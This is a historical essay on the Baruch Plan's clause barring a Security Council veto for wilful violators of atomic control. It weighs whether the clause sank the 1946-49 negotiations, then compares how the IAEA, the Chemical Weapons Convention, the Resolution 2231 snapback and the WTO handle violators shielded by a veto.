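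The covering letter also listed the paragraphs on punishment as unresolved, and singled out the words "by veto or otherwise". The Commission adopted the words anyway. Once the treaty had defined the crimes and the penalties, there would be "no legal right, by veto or otherwise" to protect a wilful violator from the consequences. Because the clause bars protection by any state, it covers both a state that shields itself and one that shields an ally. It applies only to "wilful" violations, so someone would first have to decide whether a violation was deliberate. The Commission justified the clause on the grounds that the penalties would be worthless if a state that had signed the treaty voluntarily could then veto them.

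On the morning of 30 December Gromyko asked for the veto clause to be removed but did not ask for a vote on his objections. General McNaughton of Canada supported the clause as the greatest agreement the Commission could reach. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain regretted that the Soviet Union opposed even the principle. Alexandre Parodi of France chose to focus on what the delegates had achieved. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, then dropped the idea.

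The Commission took a single vote, on Baruch's motion, and adopted the whole report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A separate vote on the veto provisions would have allowed the Soviet Union to support the rest of the report, or forced it to explain why it would not. It is therefore hard to tell from the Soviet abstention how much of the inspection system Moscow would have accepted.

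Poland's delegate, Oscar Lange, abstained. He recognized the Commission's "great work" but thought a report was of little use until the permanent members agreed on the principles. This was a realistic point about procedure, because any one of the five could block the report in the Council, but critics could also call it a Soviet ally's way of avoiding a vote.

### Whether a complying state loses anything

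A few days before the vote, Baruch had said that only would-be violators wanted a veto. Gromyko called such remarks "light-minded". Baruch's claim is appealing because the treaty would define the offences and penalties beforehand, and no state would have to sign it. A state that kept its promises would never face punishment, so it would not need a veto.

The argument depends on the judges never being wrong. Suppose a measuring error makes a refinery's accounts come up several kilograms of uranium short, and seven members of a council suspect theft and vote for an embargo. Without a veto, the innocent state cannot block the embargo and has to hope that the council will change its mind. The loss from giving up the veto depends on the chance of a false finding and the harm the sanction would do. The Soviet government had reason to think that both were high, since it expected hostile judges and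 the sanctions might include war.

A complying state would also lose its say in cases against other states. It might have to stop trading with a neighbour, or watch other powers attack an ally, on evidence it found weak. It could also become a violator without changing what it did, if the Authority revised its list of dangerous activities.

Baruch's reply works much better for inspection than for punishment. An innocent state that is inspected without good reason loses some time and perhaps some industrial secrets, and the inspection may clear its name. An unjustified embargo or bombing raid is far worse and harder to undo. Molotov made roughly the same distinction when he gave up the veto over the inspectors' daily work but kept it over punishment. An honest government that distrusted the majority might have done the same, so the demand for a veto is weak evidence of an intention to cheat,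 though this does not prove that Molotov was sincere.

The United States would have given up its own veto under the plan, but it had less to lose because it could expect to win most votes. It was also unwilling to give up the veto on other matters. On 13 December a delegate from "the youngest Republic of the world", presumably the Philippines, told the General Assembly he was confused that the Americans denounced the veto but had voted against a Cuban proposal for a conference to revise the Charter, and even against a committee to study the question (United Nations, 1946). The two positions were consistent, since Baruch had asked for an exception only for atomic energy. But they suggest that Washington, too, saw some value in a veto for a state that meant to comply.

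Keeping the veto still has a drawback, which Colombia's delegate, Eduardo Zuleta Ángel, described well in the Security Council on 25 February 1947. He argued that if an accused state or its protector could cancel the punishment, the system would work only against the countries least able to build atomic weapons. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947) records his comparison of such a scheme to squaring the circle. The main danger without the veto is that a majority punishes an innocent great power, while the main danger with it is that a guilty one goes free. In December the delegates had argued over the wording of the clause, but no wording could have removed both dangers.

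### The Security Council sends the question back

The Council debated the report in February 1947. Gromyko argued that it contradicted the Assembly's disarmament resolution of 14 December. The resolution placed the control system "within the framework of the Security Council", he said, whereas the Commission had placed it within the United Nations as a whole. Warren Austin, the American delegate, read out more of the same passage, under which the control bodies would take their powers and status from the treaties that created them. Both men quoted the resolution accurately, and it had passed unanimously partly because each side could find its own position in it.

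Austin then made an important change to the American case. He welcomed Gromyko's statement that violators must not go unpunished and said the remaining question was largely a legal one, whether states could set up enforceable safeguards within the Charter without relying on the Security Council alone to enforce them. He asked whether the Soviet Union would accept a system "outside the scope of enforcement by the Security Council". Baruch had seemed to want a Council that could punish without a veto, whereas Austin was suggesting that the treaty's members might do some of the enforcing themselves, without changing the Council's voting rules. Enforcement by members was more plausible for trade and supplies than for military force.

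Zuleta Ángel proposed a similar solution. He thought states needed neither to amend the Charter nor to formally renounce the veto. A new treaty could create an authority with enough power to enforce it, and would serve as a "supplement to the Charter", because the Charter's drafters had not known about atomic weapons. He left the legal details to the Atomic Energy Commission. But the drafters' ignorance of the bomb in 1945 doesn't by itself entitle states to bypass Article 27, and the five permanent members would still have had to consent to the supplement.

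Hasluck defended the Commission's clauses as principles that no member of the Council could deny. He asked whether anyone believed that a wilful violator should be able to protect itself with a veto. Gromyko could have asked in return who would decide that a violation was wilful. Hasluck admitted that the Commission still had to work out how to apply the principles, and he saw no need for the Council to adopt the whole report as its own.

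The Soviet Union had submitted twelve amendments on 18 February. One would have deleted the clause against a veto for violators, and another would have placed the control system within the framework of the Security Council. On 10 March the Council unanimously sent the record of its debate back to the Commission without deciding between the two texts, and asked for a second report before the Assembly's next session, according to the United Nations yearbook. The Soviet Union could have blocked any resolution that endorsed the clause against a veto, so the Council could be unanimous only because this resolution did not take a position on it.

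The Commission's working committee returned to the veto on 19 June 1947. The Soviet delegate said that unanimity was a basic principle of the Charter and that he could never agree to violate it. The French delegate separated two questions: whether the veto applied inside the control agency, and whether a government could use its Security Council veto to interfere with the agency's daily operations. He opposed letting one government paralyse inspection in that way. Australia's delegate replied to the Soviet delegate that unanimity was only the voting rule of a single organ, not a principle of the United Nations, and that the Charter promised equality to every state.

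## Whether the clause caused the talks to fail

The two sides were still arguing about the veto in the summer of 1947, but that does not prove it caused the talks to fail. In its history of the Manhattan Project, OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, attributes the Soviet abstention in December 1946 both to Moscow's unwillingness to surrender its veto and to its objection that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. If the second objection alone would have kept Moscow from agreeing, deleting Baruch's clause would not have produced a treaty.

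Anyone who blames the clause for the failure needs three premises:

1. The Soviet Union would have accepted the plan without the clause.
2. The United States would not have dropped the clause.
3. No other obstacle was enough by itself to end the talks.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that Moscow would have signed a plan without the clause. If that is true, nothing else was stopping Moscow. The third premise adds only that nothing on the American side, such as the Senate or the armed forces, would have killed the treaty. The second premise explains why the clause was still there in December, even though the American delegation could have deleted it at any time.

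### What Stalin and Molotov expected

Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The programme does not settle whether Stalin would have given up the bomb if offered acceptable terms, because a government can work on a bomb as insurance and still be willing to trade it away. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks.

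The best evidence comes from cables in Stalin's personal papers, which David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then proposed adding a control body to the Soviet disarmament plan, explaining that the Americans were attacking the plan for omitting any mention of control. Stalin approved within two days, commenting only that atomic energy should be controlled separately from other arms, because its control would be permanent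 and theirs temporary.

This sequence suggests that the Soviet Union moved towards inspection in response to bad publicity. Stalin's remark about permanent control could mean that he took the idea more seriously, but it committed him to nothing. Holloway concludes that the two men followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted his own bomb and wanted to stop the United States from gaining political advantage from its monopoly. Criticizing Baruch while offering a coherent alternative served both aims.

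Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was in a good position to know, though this is an old man's recollection, which his son published in 2009. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. So Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected from the Americans, and a believable offer to disarm early might have changed his calculation. Baruch's plan did not make that offer, because it left American disarmament to the end.

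Moscow also had objections that deleting the clause would not have resolved. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on the plan focused on its stages and asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of them. Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling organization to be American in practice. Stalin opposed foreign inspection or monitoring missions on Soviet territory. Without the clause, the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment, but an Authority it expected Americans to control would still have run the most important Soviet atomic plants.

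The first premise is therefore probably false. Some doubt remains because nobody offered Stalin the plan without the clause, and because most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, when relations were worse than in June. A softer American proposal might have had a better reception in June, but the Soviet government was already building a bomb.

### How firmly the Americans held to the clause

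Dean Acheson thought the clause was a mistake. On 2 November 1946 he told John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, that no sanction was automatic because there was no international sheriff to impose it. According to Ross's memorandum of their three-hour talk, Acheson said that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs and there would be war, with or without a clause about punishment. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk". He wanted some enforcement system in the treaty, but he didn't want the United States to rely on it much. He said Baruch had led the country into an insoluble problem by emphasizing punishment.

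Acheson also told Ross that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's closest aides, was sick of the issue and wanted to get away from both sanctions and the veto. Baruch's staff hoped to find a way out by interpreting Article 51 of the UN Charter as giving states an obligation of self-defence as well as a right. Acheson was not impressed. He was not a neutral witness, since Baruch had altered the plan that Acheson's committee had sponsored. But if he was right about Swope, some of Baruch's own delegation wanted to retreat from the clause eight weeks before the final vote.

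Baruch wanted a vote that would force the Soviet Union to declare itself, and Acheson and two colleagues agreed that nobody should dissuade him. Acheson would have preferred to treat the vote as a way of taking stock, but his assistant, Herbert Marks, argued strongly for a showdown. According to Franklin Lindsay's memorandum, Acheson told Baruch's staff on 8 November that Truman was writing to Baruch to confirm a recent note from Byrnes about their proposed course of action, presumably the vote. The president and the secretary of state thus had a chance to restrain Baruch but seem to have supported him. When Baruch resigned in January, Truman described the ten votes in favour as "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" (Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*).

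The United States never had to choose between the clause and an otherwise finished treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have left himself little room to compromise by exaggerating to the American public and political elites how important the clause was. That explains Baruch's stubbornness better than Truman's, and Baruch was gone by early January. Six weeks later Austin asked the Soviet Union whether it would accept enforcement outside the Security Council. So the second premise is true of 1946 as it happened, but it is much less certain that the United States would have held to the clause if the veto had been the last point in dispute.

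### Whether the clause was worth fighting over

Several Americans thought the veto would make no difference once a great power had broken the treaty. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, attacked the clause on these grounds in September 1946. In the passage Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he argues that a violation would leave the other signatories free to take whatever action they saw fit, including war. The columnist Walter Lippmann had made a similar criticism within a week of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

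This argument is convincing as a prediction about war between great powers. A government that believed its survival was at stake would not have waited for the Security Council's permission. The argument is weaker as law, because the end of a treaty does not release its members from the Charter's limits on force. It also does not extend to smaller violations. If a state had obstructed inspectors or run an unlicensed plant, the likely response would have been an embargo or a cut in its fuel supplies. Other governments would have been more willing to bear the cost of such a measure if the Council had ordered it.

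Even if the clause had no military value, it could still have damaged the negotiations. By Wallace's reasoning, neither side would have lost much by giving way, but neither did. The Soviet Union was protecting its position in the Security Council as a whole, where an exception for atomic energy might have become a precedent, and Baruch had publicly committed himself to the clause. Wallace and Lippmann gave good reasons for not making the clause a condition of agreement, but those reasons don't show that it was harmless once Baruch had made it one.

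### The other obstacles

Four other disputes divided the two governments, and at least one of them would probably have been enough to end the talks.

- **International ownership.** Acheson thought that an international body had to operate the mines, the production of fissionable material and its use, and that controlling only one or two of these steps was worthless. The Soviet delegates saw this as foreign control of their industry.
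- **Inspection.** Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have found out where the Soviet atomic plants were, and so what to bomb.
- **Who disarms first.** The Soviet draft put the destruction of bombs near the start, and the American plan left it to the end.
- **The American monopoly.** Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected their lead to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, held that the United States could safely give it up only after someone had found a way to outlaw war itself.

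The dispute over who would disarm first is the obstacle most likely to have been enough to make the talks fail by itself. Each government demanded a sequence that would have left the other exposed for months or years, and better drafting could not have removed that risk. Inspection is almost as likely, because the information that would have reassured one side would have endangered the other. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied the United States without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

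These disputes are hard to separate from one another or from the veto. A Soviet government that trusted the United States would have minded inspectors less, tolerated slower American disarmament and worried less about losing votes. The clause was therefore unlikely to have been the only obstacle to a treaty, so the third premise fails along with the first.

### The negotiations of 1947 and 1948

The talks went worse after the two sides moved closer on the veto, which suggests that the veto was not the main obstacle. By the middle of 1947 the Americans had raised the possibility of enforcement outside the Security Council, and the Soviet Union had accepted that the veto would not cover the inspectors' daily work. But on 26 May 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council its third report, in which the majority declared an impasse and recommended that the Commission suspend its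 work.

On 16 June Gromyko explained the deadlock to the Council in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He began with the American failure to prohibit atomic weapons. He said it would make sense to set up international control only after a decision to ban them, because control had to have a purpose. He called the American plan a scheme for an international trust in which American monopolies would give the orders. He answered the objection that a state might break a bare prohibition by saying that the same was true of any international agreement. This reply is weak, because secretly breaking most agreements does not give a state a weapon that can destroy cities. But Gromyko's main complaints in this part of the speech were about disarmament and ownership, and neither would have gone away if the Americans had given up the clause on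 punishment.

On 22 June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The Commission had already recommended stopping, so the veto blocked endorsement of the majority's plan but did not interrupt a promising negotiation.

In the autumn the Soviet Union made a larger concession. It dropped its demand that prohibition come first and proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and one controlling atomic energy, to be signed and take effect at the same time. A majority in the General Assembly still approved the Commission's plan in November. According to a Soviet directive to the delegation that month, summarized in the University of Maryland collection, proposed quotas for atomic production were no use without a ban on the weapons.

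The veto was still in dispute in 1948. On 4 November Yugoslavia's delegate, Ristić, complained that the majority wanted to place the control system outside the Security Council, and that its "one and only aim" was to evade the principle of unanimity. Stalin had broken with Yugoslavia that June, but Ristić still argued the Soviet case. In the same speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), he gave a simpler cause for the deadlock, saying there had been no progress purely because the atomic bomb existed and its owner refused to destroy it. He also objected to an agency that would control uranium from the moment it was mined, which he thought would become a vast centre of espionage.

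By November 1949, the American list of essentials no longer included punishment free of the veto. In the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), John Hickerson lists the "irreducible, minimum essentials" of a treaty: an international agency must operate every plant that makes or uses dangerous quantities of explosive material, and its staff must be able to carry out continuous, unrestricted inspection. He still supported the majority's plan as a whole and still wanted "effective means" of enforcement. The Czechoslovak delegate, Clementis, called the plan a "super-trust" and accused its supporters of avoiding any commitment on when or how they would ban the bomb. The two sides were as far apart as before, and they were now arguing mostly about who would own the plants and when the bombs would be eliminated.

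The Assembly asked the permanent members and Canada to keep consulting. It dissolved the Commission in January 1952 and replaced it with one that dealt with all kinds of armaments.

This is fairly good evidence against the clause as the main cause, but the later deadlock had causes of its own. The Soviet blockade of Berlin began in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Two governments that could not agree in those conditions might still have agreed in June 1946. The delegates' complaints in 1948 and 1949 therefore deserve more weight than their failure to agree. They complained mainly about disarmament and ownership, and *Pravda* had been making the complaint about disarmament since 1946.

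### The historians' verdicts

Historians have generally attributed the failure to causes other than the clause. Zaidi and Dafoe call it "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Their list of changes that might have made control possible includes a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role, equal military power on both sides, and leaders far more worried about an arms race, but not dropping the veto clause. They also cite Vladislav Zubok's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They concede, though, that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side, so their account is more detailed on American motives than on Soviet ones.

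Zaidi and Dafoe draw heavily on three earlier studies. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* supports their view that Baruch fixed on the veto and would accept only a deal that required the United States to give up little. They cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, which examines the Soviet side, for the claim that Moscow proposed its own plan as propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme, without expecting anyone to accept it. Barton Bernstein found an American weakness that predated the clause. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report received less criticism than it needed because American scientists in 1946 spent far more energy on winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than on examining their government's international plans.

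Shane Maddock is harsher and treats the Baruch Plan as a deliberate "propaganda ploy". If he is right, Baruch may have included the clause so that the Soviet Union would refuse it. Swope's wish to be rid of the issue fits this poorly, because he would have had little reason to tire of a ploy that was working. Zaidi and Dafoe say that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. That seems too strong a claim about everyone involved. In November Acheson was still suggesting that a committee spend one to three months studying whether the two sides could reconcile their differences, and he said so in private, where it had no propaganda value.

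The failure of the talks was overdetermined if two obstacles were each enough to end them. The talks would then have failed even if either obstacle had been removed, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither caused the failure. So showing that the talks would have failed without the clause does not rule out the clause as a cause. We also have to ask whether it would have ended the talks if the governments had settled everything else.

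### What "helped sink" can mean

If "helped sink" means that the clause was enough to end the talks, the claim requires that neither side would have yielded on it. The evidence for this is strong only on the Soviet side, whose delegates consistently refused to give up the veto over punishment. Acheson's contempt for the clause and Austin's flexibility in February 1947 suggest that Washington might have accepted something weaker if a treaty had depended on it.

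The clause more plausibly contributed to the failure than caused it. It took up much of the delegates' time in December 1946, made Baruch's position more rigid, and gave the Soviet Union a respectable legal ground for objecting. These effects would have made agreement harder, but it was already very unlikely. In his account of the Soviet cables, Holloway does not describe any decision that depended on the clause.

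The evidence best supports the view that the clause gave both governments a convenient reason for refusal. Gromyko could defend the Charter in public much more easily than he could defend a secret bomb programme. Baruch could present the Soviet attachment to the veto as a sign that Moscow meant to cheat. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he and other American officials wanted at the time to be sure that the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks collapsed. The clause probably affected how each side explained the failure more than it affected whether there would be a treaty.

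## How later treaties deal with a violator protected by a veto

No major arms control treaty since 1946 has removed the Security Council veto, but governments have worked around it in three ways. In a referral, a treaty body votes on whether a state has broken the rules and then sends the case to the Council. Under a reverse vote, a sanction takes effect unless the Council votes to stop it. Under reciprocity, two powers accept the same limits, and each may withdraw or respond in kind if the other cheats, without a collective decision.

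### Referral by the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, inspects nuclear plants, whereas Baruch's Authority would have owned them. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a violation, it must tell the state to correct it and "shall report the non-compliance" to the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and a finding requires a simple majority of those voting. The Security Council's permanent members normally sit on the Board because the Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, but they have no veto there.

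The Agency can also impose small penalties without asking the Council. The Board may stop Agency aid and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference of all members may suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds majority. These penalties matter only to a state that values the Agency's help. In June 1994 the Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, which announced within days that it was leaving the Agency. A binding embargo or military action still needs the Council's approval, which can be vetoed.

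The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board has often delayed doing so. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but referred it to the Council only in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. It made another finding on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared nuclear material, according to the resolution text in IAEA (2026). It did not send that finding to the Council until September 2026. Diplomats quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) said the vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. If the Board had a veto, Russia or China could have stopped the referral. They could still block any new sanctions in the Council.

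The IAEA has never referred a permanent member to the Security Council, and it probably never will. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states it recognizes as nuclear powers are the five permanent members, which open only the civil sites they choose. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance by June 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None of those states had a veto, although some were friendly with a permanent member.

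### North Korea and the panel of experts

The IAEA Board first reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after the government refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, after it had expelled the inspectors, and the Council took no formal action. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. No permanent member vetoed a sanctions resolution against North Korea in those thirteen years, but China opposed sanctions and the other members knew it could block them.

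The veto did not protect North Korea completely. China and Russia voted for sanctions in 2006 and for several harsher rounds through December 2017. North Korea kept building weapons, which shows that sanctions can fail to stop a weapons program even when every permanent member supports them.

In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to track how states and companies evaded the sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to vote about once a year to renew the panel's mandate. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, although thirteen of the fifteen members supported it and China abstained. The veto ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), which also reports that the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, later accused Russia of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine.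 If she was right, the veto protected Russia as well as its ally, because the panel would have had to report that Russia was breaching sanctions it had voted for.

The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force after the veto because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could block. Russia could end the monitoring because it needed regular renewal. The IAEA has its own treaty and does not depend on an annual Council vote, so no permanent member can close it down by vetoing a renewal.

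Later in 2024, eleven governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it has no authority from the Council, and states outside the group have no duty to answer its questions.

### Chemical weapons and the Syrian case

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds all five permanent members of the Security Council on the same terms as every other member state. Article XII gives most of the enforcement power to the Conference, where each member state has one vote and a two-thirds majority can decide if consensus fails. If a state ignores a request to correct a problem, the Conference may suspend its rights under the treaty. The Conference may recommend "collective measures" when a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose. It must refer especially grave cases to the General Assembly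 and the Security Council, and such a case could in principle involve a permanent member.

UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes the Convention's compliance procedures as sophisticated, with elaborate fact-finding. They are much better at establishing facts than at securing sanctions, because members can ignore a recommendation to impose them. MIRI borrowed from Article XII of the Convention for the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although it attributes the Conference's power to recommend sanctions to the Executive Council.

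Governments moved one enforcement decision on Syria from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it had only one vote. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The following June, the Convention's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, name those responsible for attacks in Syria. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. The finding had political value, but the penalty was mild for a government that had gassed its own citizens.

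The Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention has never used Article XII to suspend the rights of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and the Conference imposed no sanction. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in an ordinary election in November 2023, which reduced its influence, but it kept its vote in the Conference.

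An international court could also make a finding, but the accused can usually keep the case away from it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV*, disputes go to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent". The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has a similar rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, a commentary on the test-ban treaty, notes that the treaty's governing bodies cannot impose a settlement either.

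### How the snapback works

A permanent member's veto can keep old sanctions in place as easily as it can block new ones, and the drafters of Resolution 2231 made use of this. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, even if Russia or China objected. The Security Council unanimously adopted a mechanism that came to be known as the "snapback". The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text, which works as follows:

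1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution passes, the relief continues. Passing it takes nine votes and no veto.
4. If the resolution fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.
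5. The accusing state can stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

Russia could not protect Iran from sanctions by vetoing the resolution in the third step, because the resolution would keep the sanctions lifted and its defeat would bring them back. Britain could restore the sanctions with its own veto, even if the other fourteen members wanted to keep them lifted. The violator's protectors therefore could not block the order for sanctions. No collective finding was needed either, since the accusing state only had to believe that a serious breach had occurred. Inspection stayed with the IAEA, and governments still had to apply the sanctions themselves.

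The snapback in Resolution 2231 is the closest the Council has come to meeting Baruch's demand. Governments fixed the penalties in advance, and no permanent member could veto their return to protect the accused. But the snapback was harsher than Baruch's proposal in one way, because it let an accuser start the process without any independent judgment of guilt. Baruch had left open who would make that judgment. Even if Iran was innocent, it would have needed nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to stop the penalties from returning.

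Russia and China could accept this because the concession was narrow. It applied to another country and could bring back only sanctions they had already supported between 2006 and 2010. It was also due to end after ten years, and under paragraph 27 the deal set no precedent for any other state. A similar mechanism aimed at a permanent member would need that member's agreement beforehand. It would also need a new list of penalties, because the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member and so has none to restore.

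### The snapback in use

The first attempt to use the mechanism failed because governments disagreed about who could start it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but claimed in August 2020 that it could still send a notification, since Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Most of the Council, including Britain and France, rejected the claim. The Council's president declined to proceed, and most members considered the sanctions not to have returned.

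Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. They sent their notification on 28 August 2025, and the Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes for keeping the sanctions lifted, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes to defeat it. It still mattered that the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to impose them, even if the same nine members had supported it.

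On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for diplomacy, but their proposal also lost by nine votes to four. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), the Russian delegate then told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The United Nations Secretariat held instead that the sanctions had returned on 27 September, and it restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees them.

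Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and argued that they had no right to start the snapback process. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Both maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended for good. The European governments answer that a valid snapback cancelled most of that expiry, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains.

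The European reading fits the text better. The British delegate pointed out that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach, and paragraph 9 cancels the scheduled expiry if the old sanctions have returned. Russia and China have a more serious argument that a state in breach of an agreement should not benefit from its enforcement clause. Resolution 2231 removed the veto from the sanctions but did not name anyone to rule on that argument or other disputes about the mechanism.

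### Sanctions without monitors

Because of the dispute, the Council still had not appointed a chair for the Iran sanctions committee by September 2026, so the committee could not work. Diplomats said that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to The National. A Russian delegate said in a speech transcribed by the United Nations that Russia and China had also blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 over the issue.

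On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend by another year the mandate of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they again argued that the sanctions no longer existed. Eleven members supported the extension and two abstained. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) adds that the Council had never approved the panel's members, so the panel had not started work.

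Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's statement of 1 October, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, accepts that the panel will no longer operate. The United States has proposed an independent panel outside the Council, and the team that monitors North Korea is a possible model. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Waltz is not a neutral source, but such transfers would fit Russia's stated view that no arms embargo applies.

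The renewed sanctions have not restored effective inspection. Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons, and inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. The fighting makes it hard to judge how the sanctions would have worked by themselves. The snapback restored sanctions even though two permanent members tried to shield Iran, but it gave other governments no way to make those two members carry them out.

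### The World Trade Organization's version

A reverse vote has worked against permanent members of the UN Security Council in trade disputes. When a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rules that a country has broken trade rules, the ruling stands unless WTO members reject it by consensus. That is almost impossible because the country that won the case would have to agree. The same rule applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with tariffs. Before the WTO opened in 1995, the losing country could block the ruling by itself.

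The European Union used this procedure against an American tax break for exporters. In 2003, after the United States lost the case, the WTO allowed the EU to impose duties on about $4 billion of American goods a year. The duties began in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October, though it kept some benefits during a transition. The United States could not have blocked the finding or the permission to retaliate by voting against them.

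The stakes were much lower than in arms control, and the United States wanted to keep the benefits of the trading system. Under WTO rules, the injured country imposes the sanctions itself, which gives a large economy like the European Union much more power than a small one. The sanctions are also meant to match the harm done by the offence, and nobody could set a comparable tariff for building a forbidden weapon.

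The United States eventually found another way to stop WTO rulings. Members of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, are appointed by consensus, so the United States could block new appointments. It did so until, in December 2019, the body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear an appeal. A country that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. As with the Iran panel, a power that could not veto the sanction could still keep the enforcement system short of staff. A treaty that uses a reverse vote would need to protect its appointments and budget in the same way as its penalties.

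### Reciprocity between great powers

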